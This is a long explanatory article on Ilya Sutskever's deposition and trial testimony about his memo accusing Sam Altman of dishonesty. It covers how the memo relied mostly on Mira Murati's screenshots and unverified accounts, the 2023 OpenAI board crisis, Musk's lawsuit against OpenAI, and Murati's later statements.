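# Sutskever's testimony that his case against Altman relied largely on Mira Murati's accounts

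## What was Sutskever's memo, and how did it come before a court?

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. In autumn 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo accusing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of persistent lying, and sent it to three members of the board. The board fired Altman that November and took him back within five days.

Sutskever had to explain the memo on 1 October 2025 in a deposition, which is sworn, transcribed questioning by lawyers before a trial. The deposition was part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder. Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, and that he had not checked several of her accounts with the people named in them. Critics took this as proof that the board had removed a chief executive on the basis of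 unverified second-hand reports.

### The firing

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board stayed in control and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board had six members, and Murati was not one of them. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

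A majority of six is four, so the independent directors could not remove Altman without the vote of at least one insider. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call it planning, because for most of that time he thought too much of the board was friendly with Altman for it to be possible. Then several directors left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons, which changed the balance of the board.

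On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the independent directors voted Altman out. Sutskever invited Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, to a video call and read him a short statement. Robison (2023) reported that afternoon, in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, that the public announcement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and was supposed to keep his job, but he resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, heard of the decision moments before it took effect.

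The board said nothing more, while Altman's allies made his case for him. The investment firm Thrive had been about to close a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions. Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go through only if Altman came back. A letter demanding his return went round the company, and a majority of the staff eventually threatened to leave with him. Murati also signed the letter.

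Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever opposed it and remembered the other directors as much more open to it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

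By then he was coming to think that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. He publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and voted for reinstatement, and Altman had his job back less than five days after the firing. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what had happened. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

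### The memo

The Altman memo grew out of Sutskever's conversations with the independent directors. He testified that he had told them what he thought of Altman before he wrote anything down, and that they had shared his concern. He said one of them, "most likely" D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, but at another point he said all three might have asked together. He could not remember when the request was made.

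His later trial testimony differs slightly from his deposition. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the jury that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In the deposition, he said he had spent that long thinking about removing Altman and began collecting evidence when the directors asked for it. In both accounts, the board requested the document.

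Sutskever's memo was a collection of screenshots with his commentary, sorted under headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs" and setting them against one another. Musk's lawyer read this out as a single sentence, but Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who saw the document for The New Yorker, describe a list with "Lying" as its first item.

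Sutskever tried to keep the memo secret. Some of the images were photographs of a screen taken with a phone, apparently so that nothing would show up on company devices. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, though when Musk's lawyer asked what harm a leak would do, he cited only "a generalized concern". He left Brockman out because he was discussing the matter only with the independent directors. He said that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate.

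Sutskever also wrote the board a second memo, critical of Brockman. The Altman memo is 52 pages, but Farrow and Marantz, whose investigation is the subject of Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), give a figure of about seventy because they count both memos together. That would leave a little under twenty pages for the Brockman memo.

### What was already public about Murati

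During the crisis, the public saw Murati as the interim chief executive who eventually sided with the staff. A fuller account appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 28 March 2025, six months before the deposition, in "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", an excerpt from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. Hagey reported that Sutskever had sent the directors two documents by self-deleting email, one about Altman and one about Brockman, and that screenshots from Murati's account on Slack, the company's messaging system, supported much of the document about Altman.

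Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* called the article by far the best researched and most complete account of the firing to date. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* described it as based on dozens of interviews with insiders. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had.

The lawyers asked Sutskever about two of the article's statements about him, for which he had given no interview. He agreed that he had been waiting for the balance on the board to shift, but said he had expected OpenAI's employees to be indifferent to the firing, not to cheer it. Murati's role as a source was already known by October 2025. The deposition added Sutskever's confirmation under oath and his admission that he had taken her word for things he could have checked.

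### Musk's lawsuit and the deposition

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He left the board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, xAI. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then moved to federal court that August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted changes to OpenAI's corporate structure, the removal of both men, and damages that he said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Reuters put the damages at $150 billion. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm and had wanted control of it himself.

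Altman's honesty linked the 2023 boardroom fight to Musk's lawsuit over promises made to him as a donor years earlier. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk argued that he had faced the same deceptive conduct that OpenAI's board noticed when it fired Altman. A magistrate judge ruled before the deposition that the firing was relevant to the case, but the lawyers at the deposition still argued over how far the ruling went. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, thought it covered the termination but not the process that led to it, and she repeatedly objected to questions about the memo's details.

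Those questions came mostly from Sarah Eddy, who represented OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked how the memo had come about, and Sutskever told him that most or all of the screenshots were Murati's. Eddy then asked Sutskever whether he had verified individual passages. So most of the testimony that critics of the firing rely on came in response to questions from Altman's side, which had an interest in making the memo look weak. That helps explain which passages came up, but it does not make the answers less true.

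Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. On his lawyer's instruction, he refused to say what the stake was worth. Molo ended the day by declaring the deposition unfinished, because of that refusal and because nobody had given him the Brockman memo. Agnolucci replied that Molo had never asked for the memo.

The court largely took Molo's side. In mid-October, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Sutskever to hand over the Brockman memo and sit for a second deposition about his finances, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), which wrongly names Brockman as the memo's author. Musk's lawyers later accused Sutskever of defying the order and asked the court to hold him in contempt. In his response, reported in Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against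 Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*, he called their motion "hastily filed" and "manufactured". At trial he did say the stake was worth about $7 billion.

Agnolucci had designated the deposition highly confidential, for lawyers' eyes only, but parts of it were public within about a month. Sun (2025) wrote about it on 2 November 2025 in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, and The Information reported its release at about the same time. The public text consists of roughly thirty pages of excerpts from a transcript that runs past page 350.

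The memo was not released with Sutskever's testimony. Lawyers had marked it as Exhibit 19, and the parties agreed that Sutskever's side would keep that copy and the others would return theirs. The 52-page memo was two years old when he testified, though Sun's article could leave readers thinking he wrote it for the lawsuit. Only a few people have seen the document, so everyone else who discusses it is relying on passages that lawyers read aloud or reporters described.

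### The trial and the verdict

Musk originally brought 26 claims. OpenAI (2026) told the court in April that four remained for trial against it and its executives: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, and lasted three weeks.

The firing took up much of the trial. Toner, McCauley and Murati all gave evidence. Sutskever testified on 11 May, stood by his description of Altman's conduct, and said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Musk's lawyers used this testimony to argue that the jury should not believe Altman either. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Molo's closing argument: "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win." Eddy told the jurors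 that Musk was the one whom no document or other witness supported.

The nine jurors did not have to choose between them, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued since at least October 2025 that he had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. In *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for the Washington Post, told Bennett and Holmes that this needed a trial because the two sides disagreed on a question of fact, namely when Musk learned of OpenAI's steps towards becoming a business. The jury's role was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the case.

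Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, and that their answer to it disposed of the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Although they heard weeks of testimony about Altman's honesty, they therefore made no finding on whether he lied to his colleagues or whether what Murati told Sutskever was accurate.

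Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As of 19 May he had only announced the appeal, although The Decoder headlined its report *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported publicly.

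## What did Sutskever say about where his evidence came from?

The public excerpts of Sutskever's deposition cover pages 128 to 132, 166 to 169, 300 to 312 and 349 to 353. Almost everything he said about his sources is on page 128, where Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked how he had written the Altman memo, and on pages 304 to 309, where OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked him about parts of it. Eddy questioned him near the end of the session, which Sutskever's lawyer, Agnolucci, refused to extend past seven hours, and most of his answers to her are a few words long.

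Both lawyers referred to testimony that is missing from the excerpts. Page 128 begins partway through a discussion of two screenshots. Before Eddy questioned him, Sutskever had gone over some of the same memo pages with Molo and described a conversation with Helen Toner about Altman's "management problems". The missing passages may contain more about what he had observed himself. According to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), the court unsealed partial depositions of most of the key figures, including Sutskever, before the trial, so more of his testimony may be public than the four page ranges excerpted here.

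### The screenshots

When Molo asked whether he had been careful about what he put in the memo, Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful". Without being asked about sources, he added that the screenshots came from Murati, "most or all, I don't remember". He said he had included them "to paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

A case of that kind does not depend on any one incident. Fortune (2026) quotes Toner as saying that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior". But a pattern is more convincing when several people have noticed it separately. If one person supplied most of the examples, her mistakes or grievances could affect many of them.

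Sutskever's answer was about screenshots, which could have shown messages Murati wrote, messages she received, or an exchange between two other people. We therefore can't tell how close she was to an event from the fact that she supplied a screenshot about it.

### The claims Eddy asked about

Eddy directed Sutskever to about ten of the memo's 52 pages. The table lists the claims and documents she raised there. "Not asked" means the public pages contain no question on the point.

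| Claim or document in the memo | Source, according to Sutskever | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap had told her | No. He did not speak to Lightcap |
| Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | No. He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the deployment safety board (DSB) | Murati, who also supplied all the screenshots in this section | No. He did not speak to Kwon |
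| Altman pitted Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Not asked about Amodei by name |
| Altman would not take a position on Dario Amodei's conditions | Unclear: not asked | Not asked |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things | Sutskever himself, for what Altman told him. Unclear for what Altman told Pachocki | Not asked |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Unclear: not asked, though Murati is the likely source | No. He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
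| Murati's review of Altman (screenshot) | Murati | Not asked |
| Texts between Altman and Brockman (screenshot) | Probably Murati. He first said he did not remember | Not asked |

The claim about Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran before he became OpenAI's chief executive, had passed through at least two people before reaching Sutskever. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects" and setting people against each other there. Eddy suggested that he had based this on a conversation between Murati and Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever corrected her, saying he had based it on his own conversation with Murati, who had told him about hers with Lightcap. The excerpts contain nothing on how Lightcap knew.

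On the same page, Sutskever had written that Brockman lost his job at Stripe, the payments company where he worked before OpenAI, in much the same way. Brockman could have confirmed or denied the story. He told the court that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" until the firing, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not gone to Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me." She pressed him, and he said he "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

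Eddy later asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to any of the people named in the memo, and Sutskever again said that it had not occurred to him. Brockman or Lightcap might have told Altman, and Sutskever had gone to some trouble to keep the memo secret from him, but he did not give this as a reason. By his own account, he did not weigh the value of checking against the risk of a leak.

Eddy spent longest on the section that Sutskever had headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and Jason Kwon, a senior executive. Eddy asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by his discussions with Altman. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," Sutskever said. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He also conceded that he had not really known whether Altman wanted it to,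 although in 2023 he thought he knew.

The accusation in that heading depends on both what Altman told Murati about Kwon's opinion and what Kwon actually thought. Murati could say directly what Altman had told her. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she has since testified that Altman falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the board. Kwon was the person to ask about his own opinion, and his answer could have shown whether Altman had misrepresented him. The model's eventual route to release, which Eddy also asked about, would not have settled that.

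Murati was also directly involved in the episode that Sutskever listed as "Daniela versus Mira". Daniela Amodei was an OpenAI executive until she and her brother Dario left to found Anthropic. Sutskever said Murati told him that Altman had pitted the two women against each other.

The next entry, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", was about Dario Amodei's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Eddy asked why Sutskever blamed Altman for what Amodei wanted. Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, though he said he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of what they were. The entry names Sutskever as one of the people involved, so he may have known some of this directly, but Eddy did not ask whether he did.

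Sutskever's clearest first-hand evidence concerned Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded him as chief scientist. Sutskever had written that in this episode Altman lied, undermined both him and Murati, and set Pachocki against him. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman was telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had told him, but he must have learned what Altman had told Pachocki from Pachocki or someone else, and the excerpts do not identify that source.

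Eddy then asked Sutskever whether he had thought the conflicting statements were lies. The question was fair, since a manager can contradict himself by changing his mind. Sutskever never answered it. Agnolucci objected that the questions were "bordering on harassing the witness", the lawyers argued about relevance, and Eddy moved on.

Diane Yoon, who ran OpenAI's human resources, was a potential witness to Altman's alleged retaliation against Murati. Sutskever had noted in the memo that Yoon was present at meetings between Murati and Altman, but he did not talk to her. The same section included a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman. The review is good evidence of what Murati thought of Altman, but on its own it cannot show that he retaliated against her for it.

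Sutskever was least certain about the texts between Altman and Brockman. He said he did not remember how he got them. Eddy asked whether they came from Murati, and he answered, "Oh, I think they came from Mira Murati, yes." Nobody asked how Murati had obtained them, and the excerpts do not include what the two men wrote. If the screenshot of the texts is genuine, it preserves their own words, so it does not depend on Murati's memory or judgement the way the Y Combinator story does.

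### Sutskever's view of second-hand knowledge

Sutskever discussed second-hand knowledge while answering questions about GPT-4 Turbo. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position on the safety review. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". She asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, and he said such knowledge "can be very useful" but is "an invitation for further investigation".

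The admission and the "No" deserve equal weight. Sutskever had less confidence in how he had learned something, but he had not learned anything that made him think it was wrong. Eddy had been asking about one model and one safety review, so it would be a stretch to treat the "No" as a fresh endorsement of all 52 pages. Still, this is the only place in the excerpts where anyone asked Sutskever whether new facts had changed his mind, and his answer did not help OpenAI.

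In the memo, Sutskever also suggested at several points that the directors talk to particular people. Eddy mentioned two of them, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, who both worked on research at OpenAI. On another page, Sutskever had named Peter Welinder, a product executive, as a witness. He would have had little reason to direct the board to people who might contradict him if he wanted it to take every claim on trust.

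Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up his suggestions about McGrew and Ryder. To his knowledge, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing anyone named in the memo. His testimony leaves open whether the independent directors made inquiries without telling him.

Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had shown the final version of the memo to Murati, who had supplied most of its evidence. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" but had no definite memory of it. He said he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the board, so no other colleague had a chance to correct it.

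### The rushed process

Eddy also asked whether the process before Altman's removal had been correct. Sutskever did not answer yes or no, but said, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed." He attributed this to the inexperience "in board matters" of the board, which included him. The excerpts do not show which steps he thought were rushed.

Eddy's other questions on the subject concerned Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had not dealt with either of them often in 2023. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's premises about as often as there were board meetings, and he did not think Toner had attended every meeting in person. He thought both had "some familiarity" with the company's operations, though he found it hard to judge. Eddy was plainly trying to show that the directors did not know the company well. That point weakens the case made by the memo's defenders, because directors with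 little daily contact with the staff would have had to depend more on what insiders told them, and would have had more reason to check it.

Sutskever's answers to Eddy also showed that he had not been a natural ally of Toner's. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed her possible departure from the board with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. Within weeks, he voted with her to remove Altman.

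### Sutskever's testimony at the trial

Sutskever testified in person for about an hour on 11 May 2026, as part of Musk's case. Because Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI, Musk's lawyers had asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them ask him leading questions even though they had called him. WIRED reports that the judge refused but gave lawyers on both sides extra leeway.

Sutskever's account of the firing was close to his deposition testimony. According to Fortune, he confirmed that he had written the memo and that it blamed Altman's lying for a loss of trust and productivity. He told the jury that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help anyone reach a grand goal. He again criticised the board for rushing and for its inexperience. He also said the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", a complaint that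 does not appear in the deposition excerpts.

Several reporters covered his testimony, and none mentions his being asked who supplied the screenshots or whether he had checked Murati's accounts. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) comes closest, paraphrasing him as saying that he prepared the document with some other people at OpenAI, without naming them. That would be consistent with Murati supplying screenshots, but "some other people" suggests more than one helper, and in the deposition he named only her.

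OpenAI's lawyers could have used the trial to revisit Sutskever's failure to check Murati's accounts, but they may have had less reason to by then. Sutskever was also testifying that Musk was never promised that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which was central to the company's defence. Attacking his judgement about Altman would have risked weakening a useful witness against Musk. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, quotes OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt emphasising that testimony outside the jury's hearing.

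Reuters' statement that Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence doesn't match the deposition or other coverage of the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes him as thinking about his concerns for about a year, and Wang likewise writes of a year of concerns about Altman's leadership. Reuters also reports, in the same article, that he confirmed he had been thinking about taking action for at least that long. Reuters most likely confused the year he spent thinking about removing Altman with his later work collecting screenshots.

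If Sutskever spent a year collecting the evidence, he probably had plenty of time to verify what Murati told him. If he assembled the screenshots only after the directors asked for them, it is easier to understand why he didn't check, though he never offered lack of time as an excuse.

### What he did not say

Sutskever said that he had not verified several of the memo's claims and that he had known less about the safety review than he thought. In the public parts of the deposition and the reported trial testimony, he did not say that any of the claims were false. He was still describing Altman's conduct to the jury in the same terms two and a half years after he wrote the memo.

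Sutskever attributed "most or all" of the screenshots to Murati, but he did not say that everything came from her. He had given the independent directors his opinion of Altman before they asked him for any screenshots. In the public pages, nobody asked how he had formed that opinion. He presumably based it partly on working with Altman for eight years, as in the Pachocki episode. Murati may also have contributed to it, since he told the jury that the two of them had been discussing Altman's removal for a long time.

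## Has Murati stood by what she gave him?

Sutskever relied on Murati's word for much of the Altman memo, so its value depends partly on whether she still vouches for what she told him. She has said more than once that she stands by the feedback she gave the board, and she has repeated under oath one of the memo's most serious accusations. She has also maintained since March 2024 that she did not support the firing.

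### What she denied in 2024

The New York Times reported Murati's part in the firing on 7 March 2024, while she was still OpenAI's chief technology officer under Altman. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024), the newspaper's sources said she had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had also shared her concerns with the board. In their account, she had called him manipulative and said he undermined people who challenged him or took too long to decide.

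Murati replied the same evening in a Slack note to OpenAI's staff (Isaac, 2024) and also posted a statement on X. The technology newsletter Ben's Bites quotes the note's main passages. She wrote that she and Altman had a "strong and productive partnership" and that she had not been shy about giving him feedback. When individual directors asked her about him, she wrote, she told them "all feedback Sam already knew". She denied that this made her "responsible for" the old board's actions or that she had supported them. According to The Decoder, she accused former directors of trying to make her a scapegoat and said that she had "fought the actions aggressively".

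Murati denied causing or supporting the firing, but she did not deny criticising Altman to directors or retract any of the criticism. Some coverage missed this difference. The Decoder's headline said she denied involvement in the firing, and Fortune (2024) wrote in September 2024 that she had denied complaining to the board about Altman's management. At most, she had disputed who started her conversations with directors.

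Sutskever's lawyer made a similar denial that month. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024) reproduces a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern found it implausible that, as the lawyer had said, Sutskever did not approach the board about Altman. Given Sutskever's later testimony about his talks with the directors, the lawyer's statement could be true only in the narrow sense that a director raised the subject first. Murati's statement may be narrow in the same way.

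Murati's remark that Altman already knew all the feedback referred only to what she told directors herself. Much of her material reached them through Sutskever, and some of it, such as the story about Y Combinator, was not feedback on Altman's work at OpenAI.

### Her statements in 2026

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. In April 2026 she gave The New Yorker a statement for its investigation of Altman. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) quotes one sentence from it, "We need institutions worthy of the power they wield", and reports that she had told the board what she was seeing and stood by it.

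She repeated this in June, after the trial, in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, transcribed as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She said she had given the board feedback when it asked, and added, "I stand by that." When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, Murati answered that governance and decision-making "should not hinge on one person". The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* describes her as dodging the question, which seems fair.

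The core of her account has barely changed since 2024, although her interests have. By 2026 she was running a competing company, so she had less reason to protect Altman and perhaps some reason to hurt him. Three members of her founding team, including two co-founders, had gone back to OpenAI that January. A sceptic could discount her 2026 statements on those grounds. The March 2024 note is harder to discount, because she was working for Altman then and had strong reason to disown her complaints, but she still did not say they were wrong.

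### Her testimony about the safety board

On 6 May 2026, the jury watched a recording of Murati's deposition. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she testified Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

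Murati said that after speaking to Altman she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She said there was "misalignment" between the two men and that what they were telling her was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

Peters does not name the model, but this is almost certainly the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had no first-hand knowledge of Kwon's opinion or of how the model came to be released. Murati did, because she had spoken to both Altman and Kwon about it and had dealt with the review herself.

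Her testimony also makes Sutskever's failure to check with Kwon look less serious. Murati says she had asked Kwon herself, and her complaint was that his answer did not match Altman's, though Eddy's questions at Sutskever's deposition gave the impression that nobody had asked him. Sutskever was therefore passing on the result of a check someone else had made, which was more than office gossip. He still should have called Kwon, since that was the only way to find out whether Murati had reported Kwon's answer correctly.

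It is less clear that Altman lied. If Murati is right, he told her something false about the legal department's view, but he may have done so deliberately, misunderstood Kwon, or taken a vague answer as clearance. Peters does not report that Murati was present for whatever Kwon told Altman. The best evidence would be Kwon's own account or messages between him and Altman from the time.

Peters's report includes no reply from Altman or Kwon to this testimony. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them." IBTimes UK notes that Altman disputed or did not recall several of the events in The New Yorker's investigation, but does not say which. Kwon is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so he would not be a disinterested witness either.

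According to Murati, the model got its safety review because she did not rely on what Altman had told her. The episode is therefore evidence about his honesty rather than about an unreviewed release.

Murati also agreed in her deposition with descriptions of Altman as undermining her and setting executives against each other. Sutskever had listed both faults on the memo's first page, along with a third, lying, of which the safety board episode is an example. But agreeing with a general description is weaker evidence than recounting an event, and Peters gives no details of the conflicts Murati had in mind.

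### The complaints of September 2022

Murati had written down some of her complaints about Altman long before Sutskever began collecting screenshots. A document of hers dated 30 September 2022, about a year before Sutskever's memo, came out as evidence in the trial. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, calls it a list of complaints about Altman and his management style that Murati apparently shared with him directly. It may be the private memo that The New York Times had reported, though Field does not make the connection.

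Most of the complaints are about how Altman ran the company. Murati wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". She said OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly, because staff were under constant pressure to change priorities and move people around. She also said that the company's most-cited goal was to reach $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's view was that it did not matter how they got there. Another complaint was that he and the executive team disagreed about how important the applied AI team was.

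Murati wanted Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. "I don't want to find out from others," she wrote, adding that his way of doing things undermined the company's leadership. She had noticed that he would tell her a person or project was failing while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She proposed, among other things, that he "get informed" and use official channels when he wanted changes.

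The document predates Sutskever's case, so Murati could not have written it to help him. It also supports her claim that Altman had already heard at least some of what she told the directors. But none of the passages Field quotes accuses Altman of lying. The closest is her complaint that he said two things at once, and there she was describing a manager who judged work he did not follow closely. The accusation about the safety board came later and was more serious.

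This document also resembles the story about Y Combinator that Murati later gave Sutskever. Both include complaints of chaos and of too many projects at once. Altman may have behaved the same way in both jobs. But someone who has already formed a view of her boss may also remember the parts of another person's story that fit it, which is one reason Sutskever should have gone to Brad Lightcap, Murati's source.

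In her deposition, Murati stood by the 2022 criticisms and said that her concerns were "completely management related". She said she had "an incredibly hard job" and wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her ability to do it. That makes it difficult to present her as a whistleblower who thought OpenAI's technology was unsafe in Altman's hands. The safety board episode is still relevant, because an executive who cannot rely on what her boss tells her about legal clearance also has a management problem.

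### Her conduct during the crisis

Field reports that the directors signed the document dismissing Altman and promoting Murati on 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Keach Hagey's account, the board was counting on Murati's support, but it had that support only briefly.

At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. When the board issued a statement on the Sunday defending its decision, Murati texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and a firm supporter of Altman, that she was "not putting [her] name on this", by Field's account.

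Murati and Altman then exchanged 78 texts over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Fortune reports that the texts came out at the trial. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things looked "directionally good or bad", and Murati told him they were "very bad". She told him that the directors did not want him in the meeting and had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". She also said that they were about to appoint a new chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

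By early Monday, Murati had heard the directors' reasons for their decision, some of which had come from her, and she was still trying to reverse it. When Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, she said yes. These texts show that she didn't back Altman only because nobody had explained the decision to her.

Murati was the first of more than 750 employees to sign the staff letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signatories criticised how the board had removed Altman and objected to its replacing Murati as interim chief executive. That Monday morning she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed too. She asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the OpenAI team so that it would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind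 and Musk.

Murati says she acted as she did to save the company. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she told Chang that it would quite likely have "imploded" if she had not acted. She also told Chang that the board had no transition plan and that, in hindsight, she would have considered that for longer before going ahead. Her message about losing researchers fits this explanation, because she was worried about staff leaving as well as about Altman's job.

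Helen Toner was much less forgiving. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. According to Toner, Murati was waiting "to see which way the wind would blow". She did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and failed to see that she was the person best placed to do that.

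Toner was a party to the dispute. She had lost her board seat over the firing, and in 2024 Murati had accused former directors of shifting the blame onto her. But the documents support Toner's main complaint. Employees were demanding reasons for the decision, and Murati knew that her own complaints were among them, yet she put her name at the top of a letter attacking the board. When Chang put Toner's remark to Murati, she replied that OpenAI would probably have imploded without her. This addresses the charge of passivity, but it does not explain why she kept her part from the staff.

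### Whether this weakens her evidence

Murati could have believed both that Altman misled his colleagues and that firing him without a plan would destroy the company. Field concludes that her documents "mostly confuse her own story", which they do if the story is that she opposed Altman in October and supported him in November. But in 2022 she had asked Altman to change, and in the passages Field quotes she did not ask anyone to remove him. She could have acted as she did during the crisis without believing that he had told her the truth about the safety board.

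Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman is harder to reconcile with her 2024 note. If he was right, the note was misleading by omission, even if every sentence in it was true. She could have discussed removing Altman without wanting it, let alone wanting it done overnight, but OpenAI's employees would surely have liked to know about those discussions before they signed her letter.

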